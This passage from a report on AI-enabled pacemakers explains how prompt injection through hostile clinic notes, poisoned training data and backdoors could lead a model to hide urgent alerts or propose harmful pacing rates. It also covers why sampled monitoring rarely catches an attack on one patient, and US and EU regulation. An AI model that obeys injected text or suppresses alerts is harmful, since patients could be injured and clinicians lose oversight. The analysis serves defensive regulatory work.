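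Even perfect limits on an implant's settings can't stop a model from mishandling its alerts. Suppose the wire to the woman's heart begins to fail and the implant reports it. A hostile note misleads the model that sorts the clinic's alerts, and the model marks the report as a known, harmless fault. Nobody at the clinic learns of the problem, and the implant keeps sending pulses down the failing wire as its settings require. The limits don't help because the implant has received no command to reject.

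A simple rule could prevent this. Ordinary software would forward every alert of certain kinds to the staff, and the model could add a comment or move an alert up the list but never remove one. Staff would spend more time on alerts under this rule, and the clinic wanted the model partly to reduce the number they have to read.

### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

A clinician's approval is the only safeguard on the route in which someone considers whether 40 is right for this woman, but it is also the least predictable. Studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions, give some idea of how often such a check fails.

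In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a poisoned advisory model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73%. Advice from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures explaining the model's reasoning did not significantly help.

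Neither study involved pacemakers, and a cardiologist may find a strange pacing rate easier to question than a doubtful shadow on an X-ray. But the wrong suggestions in these studies did not come with arguments written to persuade. In the medical injection experiments, the hostile text often included plausible reasons or invented studies, which the model could pass on to the reader. A clinician's review would probably stop many harmful settings but let a substantial share through.

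The design of the review probably matters as much as the reviewer's skill. A cardiologist who reads the implant's measurements and chooses a setting before seeing the model's can't anchor on the model's number. This takes longer than approving the model's setting, so a manufacturer selling the product as a way to save time would be reluctant to require it.

### What US law requires on device security

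Since 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for "cyber devices", meaning those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A new pacemaker with a home monitor almost certainly qualifies. Its manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the product goes on sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, supply updates, and provide a list of all the product's software components (a software bill of materials).

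These duties would help most against the ordinary break-ins that security researchers have demonstrated, but they fit a language model less well. The list of components could name the model and its version, but it would not show what text the model was trained on, or whether 250 of the training documents contained a trigger. A patch can correct a programming error in a home monitor, but nobody can yet patch a language model so that it reliably separates instructions from data.

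In February 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on how it expects manufacturers to meet these duties, replacing a version from June 2025. According to the FDA's notice, the guidance gives recommendations on security design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit before they sell a device. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it has to convince the FDA in some other way that it meets these duties.

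An FDA draft guidance of January 2025 dealt more directly with AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025), the threats it listed included data poisoning, model theft, data leaks and inputs crafted to deceive a model. The published summary of the list does not mention prompt injection, though deceptive inputs are the closest category. The draft asked manufacturers to describe such risks in their applications and plan how to manage them. The FDA's bulletin described the draft as "not for implementation at this time". The agency took comments until April 2025 and does not seem to have issued a final version.

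An advisory product might avoid all of this if the law doesn't count it as a device. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and another article in the National Law Review lists the criteria. Software that analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system doesn't qualify, so a model that interprets a pacemaker's recordings would probably need authorisation. A model that reads only clinic notes and guidelines, and recommends a pacing rate to a cardiologist who can check its reasons, might not. But an attacker could most easily put hostile text in those notes and guidelines, so the exemption could cover a product more open to injection than one the FDA reviews.

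### What the FDA's discussion paper says about security

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI goes further than the earlier documents, at least in what it names. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains the FDA's proposal for testing devices before they go on sale. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its account is the most detailed.

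Under the proposal, a manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks that cover up to ten elements, depending on what the device does and how risky it is. The second safety element, which includes prompt injection, concerns whether the device stays within its intended task. Testers would try hostile prompts, injected instructions, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the subject. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail. Another element treats false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure. Mindgard exploited a similar weakness when it gave Doctronic's chatbot invented announcements.

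The manufacturer would test the finished product, including its real filters, retrieval software and limits on settings, rather than the underlying model alone. This is sensible because resistance to injection varies so much with where and how a model is used.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA envisages that the manufacturer would set in advance how resistant the device must be. A failure rate that looks excellent for a chatbot could be alarming for a model that sends settings to pacemakers. Benchmarks of this kind would also be unlikely to find a backdoor.

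After the benchmarks, the manufacturer would confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. One option is shadow deployment, in which the model works on live data but nobody acts on its output. For a pacemaker, the manufacturer could record for months which settings the model would have chosen and compare them with the doctors' choices. This would measure ordinary mistakes well, but the manufacturer would learn little about attacks unless the testers also planted hostile notes, because real ones seem to be very rare.

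According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the paper also suggests that some devices should be tested with the human and AI as a team. Testers could plant a false note, let the model advise a group of cardiologists, and count how many harmful settings the cardiologists approved. This would measure how often a hostile output changes treatment much better than an attack success rate does, but none of the injection studies on medical models did it.

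Innolitics also states that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, in which a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. By the official count, no authorised device uses generative AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign of one. These statements may conflict only because the FDA doesn't count a device whose language model doesn't make the decisions. If Innolitics has described it correctly, UpDoc is a real example of the structure that would best protect a pacemaker patient, in which the language model handles free text but the system can take only a fixed set of actions.

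### The three versions on the FDA's two axes

The discussion paper *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides its axis of action into four levels: non-directive information, action-directing information, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action.

In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice on a cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin ranks high even though it is only information. A recommended pacing rate for a pacemaker-dependent patient is surely closer to the insulin advice.

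| Form of the scenario | Activity | Harm if wrong, for a dependent patient |
|---|---|---|
| In-implant | Fully autonomous | Severe |
| Remote control, no approval | Fully autonomous | Severe |
| Remote control, clinician approves each change | Supervised action | Severe |
| Advisory, proposes an exact setting | Action-directing | Severe |
| Advisory, sorts alerts | Non-directive on its face | Severe if it hides an urgent alert |
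| Advisory, summarises data | Non-directive | Varies with what the summary leaves out |

The alert sorter's placement is debatable. It gives no advice, but staff who never see an alert can't judge whether the model was right to hide it. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA recognises a similar problem with signal-processing functions, which may give non-directive information but still carry significant risk because users can't check the output. The FDA also treats the first axis as a continuum. According to Hall Render, the agency notes that a phrase such as "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive, and that a conversation may become more directive as it goes on.

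The risk also depends on the user. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to treat functions for patients or general doctors as riskier than the same functions for specialists, who are better able to spot an error. The woman's family doctor would be less likely than her cardiologist to notice that 40 was wrong for her.

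The axes leave out part of the risk in the pacemaker scenario. Lenz compares them to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk in medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In her reading, a more independent device has less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This works for accidental errors, but the probability of an attack also depends on who can reach the model's input. For example, two models that choose pacing rates without approval occupy the same place on the grid, even if one reads only the implant's measurements and the other also reads imported notes. A clerk at an outside clinic could attack the second model but not the first. Also asking who can write to the model's input would separate them.

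According to Covington, the grid also does not settle whether a function counts as a medical device, how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions relate to the three existing device classes.

### Agentic systems, model files and monitoring

The FDA separately asked for views on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps or use other software as tools. Hall Render cites controlling another medical device as an example of an agentic function that the agency would regulate. The remote-control version of the pacemaker scenario fits that description.

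One proposed benchmark tests whether such systems stop for human approval before taking an irreversible action. A manufacturer could argue that a new pacing rate is reversible because the next command can undo it. But if the new rate causes a patient to fall, another command cannot undo the injury. If the FDA adopts this test, whether a pacemaker model needs a clinician's approval for each change will depend on how the agency defines "irreversible."

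The FDA suggests that when a manufacturer builds on another company's model, the model's developer could voluntarily submit a confidential file to the agency. The file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, known failures and safety measures, and include a commitment to announce updates. With the developer's permission, a pacemaker manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application. Submitting the file would not get the model approved for any medical use, and the manufacturer would remain responsible for the finished device.

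Such a file could make poisoning a little harder to overlook, for example by showing that a developer had taken medical facts from an unvetted crawl of the web. It would not reveal a few hundred poisoned documents, because the developer wouldn't know about them either. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

The model's developer may also update it without the pacemaker manufacturer requesting it, and the new version may respond differently to the same hostile note. The FDA is considering whether manufacturers should repeat the original benchmarks after each change. Innolitics would run them every night, so that manufacturers notice even unannounced updates.

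The most disputed proposal is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of the model and that real use reveals failures nobody predicted. Lenz doubts this will happen because the FDA has allowed such trade-offs on paper before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

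Monitoring is weak against an attack on one person. The FDA's options include having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs. If they review a random share *f* of the outputs and an attack corrupts *k* of them, the chance that at least one corrupted output is in the sample is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If reviewers checked a random 1% of outputs, they would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of 200 outputs corrupted by a hostile guideline, but only a 1% chance of seeing a single output corrupted by a note aimed at one patient. They would still have to recognise the output as wrong, and the patient might already have received the setting. The FDA has asked whether AI supervisors could do some of the monitoring, but a supervisor that read the same hostile text would not be an independent check.

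### What the comments asked for

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice.

Healthcare provider organisations want developers, not doctors, to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Healthcare Dive reported that when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices in use, medical groups likewise wanted manufacturers to be responsible for reporting, while patients wanted stronger reporting and device companies wanted no new requirements.

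The providers' argument is convincing for fixed limits and injection tests, which only the manufacturer can build or run properly. A cardiologist can't inspect a model for backdoors. But hospitals decide which outside records they import and which accounts can write to a patient's file, and a manufacturer has little control over either. If the law made manufacturers liable for everything, they might block the model from reading imported notes, which would close the easiest route for an attack but also remove some of the model's benefit.

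The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes in principle. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay useful products, discourage investment or let other countries take the lead. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two manufacturers might otherwise place similar devices differently. It is also concerned that sharp boundaries on the grid could make a small change in a product's description bring much heavier requirements, leading companies to design around the boundaries.

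That fear is reasonable. A pacemaker manufacturer, for example, could add an approval button to the remote-control version and move it from autonomous to supervised action, even if clinicians approved every setting without reading it. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider how a product's output leads to treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. Given the results on automation bias, the FDA should look for evidence that reviewers catch errors, not only that the product includes a review step.

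Binding rules are probably some way off. The head of the FDA's digital health centre told the news outlet STAT that the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington expects this to take months or years and notes that the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices led to major guidance only years later. Lawyers also disagree about the agency's powers. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before sale fit existing procedures and that only the monitoring ideas may need new authority. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

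### Europe and the guidance for industrial control

The European Union has written some of these protections into law but postponed them. Under its AI Act of 2024, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs certification by an outside body, as pacemakers do. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also requires human oversight and mentions automation bias. Amendments in 2026 delayed these duties until August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the medical device rules, so the eventual duties could differ.

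Until then, a pacemaker with a language model would still have to meet the EU's medical device regulation, which requires manufacturers to manage risks and protect their software against unauthorised access. Those requirements cover the security of the connection well, but they were not written for an authorised model that follows instructions in a stranger's note.

The clearest official statement on language models and safety comes from outside medicine. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is equipment that controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a waterworks. The agencies advise that AI such as language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for this equipment. They also favour designs that send data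 out to the AI without giving it standing access to the controls.

The guidance is not binding and does not cover implants. Ordinary home monitoring already follows the second piece of advice, because it sends no pacing settings back to the implant. The remote-control version would send them, and a manufacturer that wanted to build it would have to justify giving a pacemaker less protection than the guidance recommends for a water pump.
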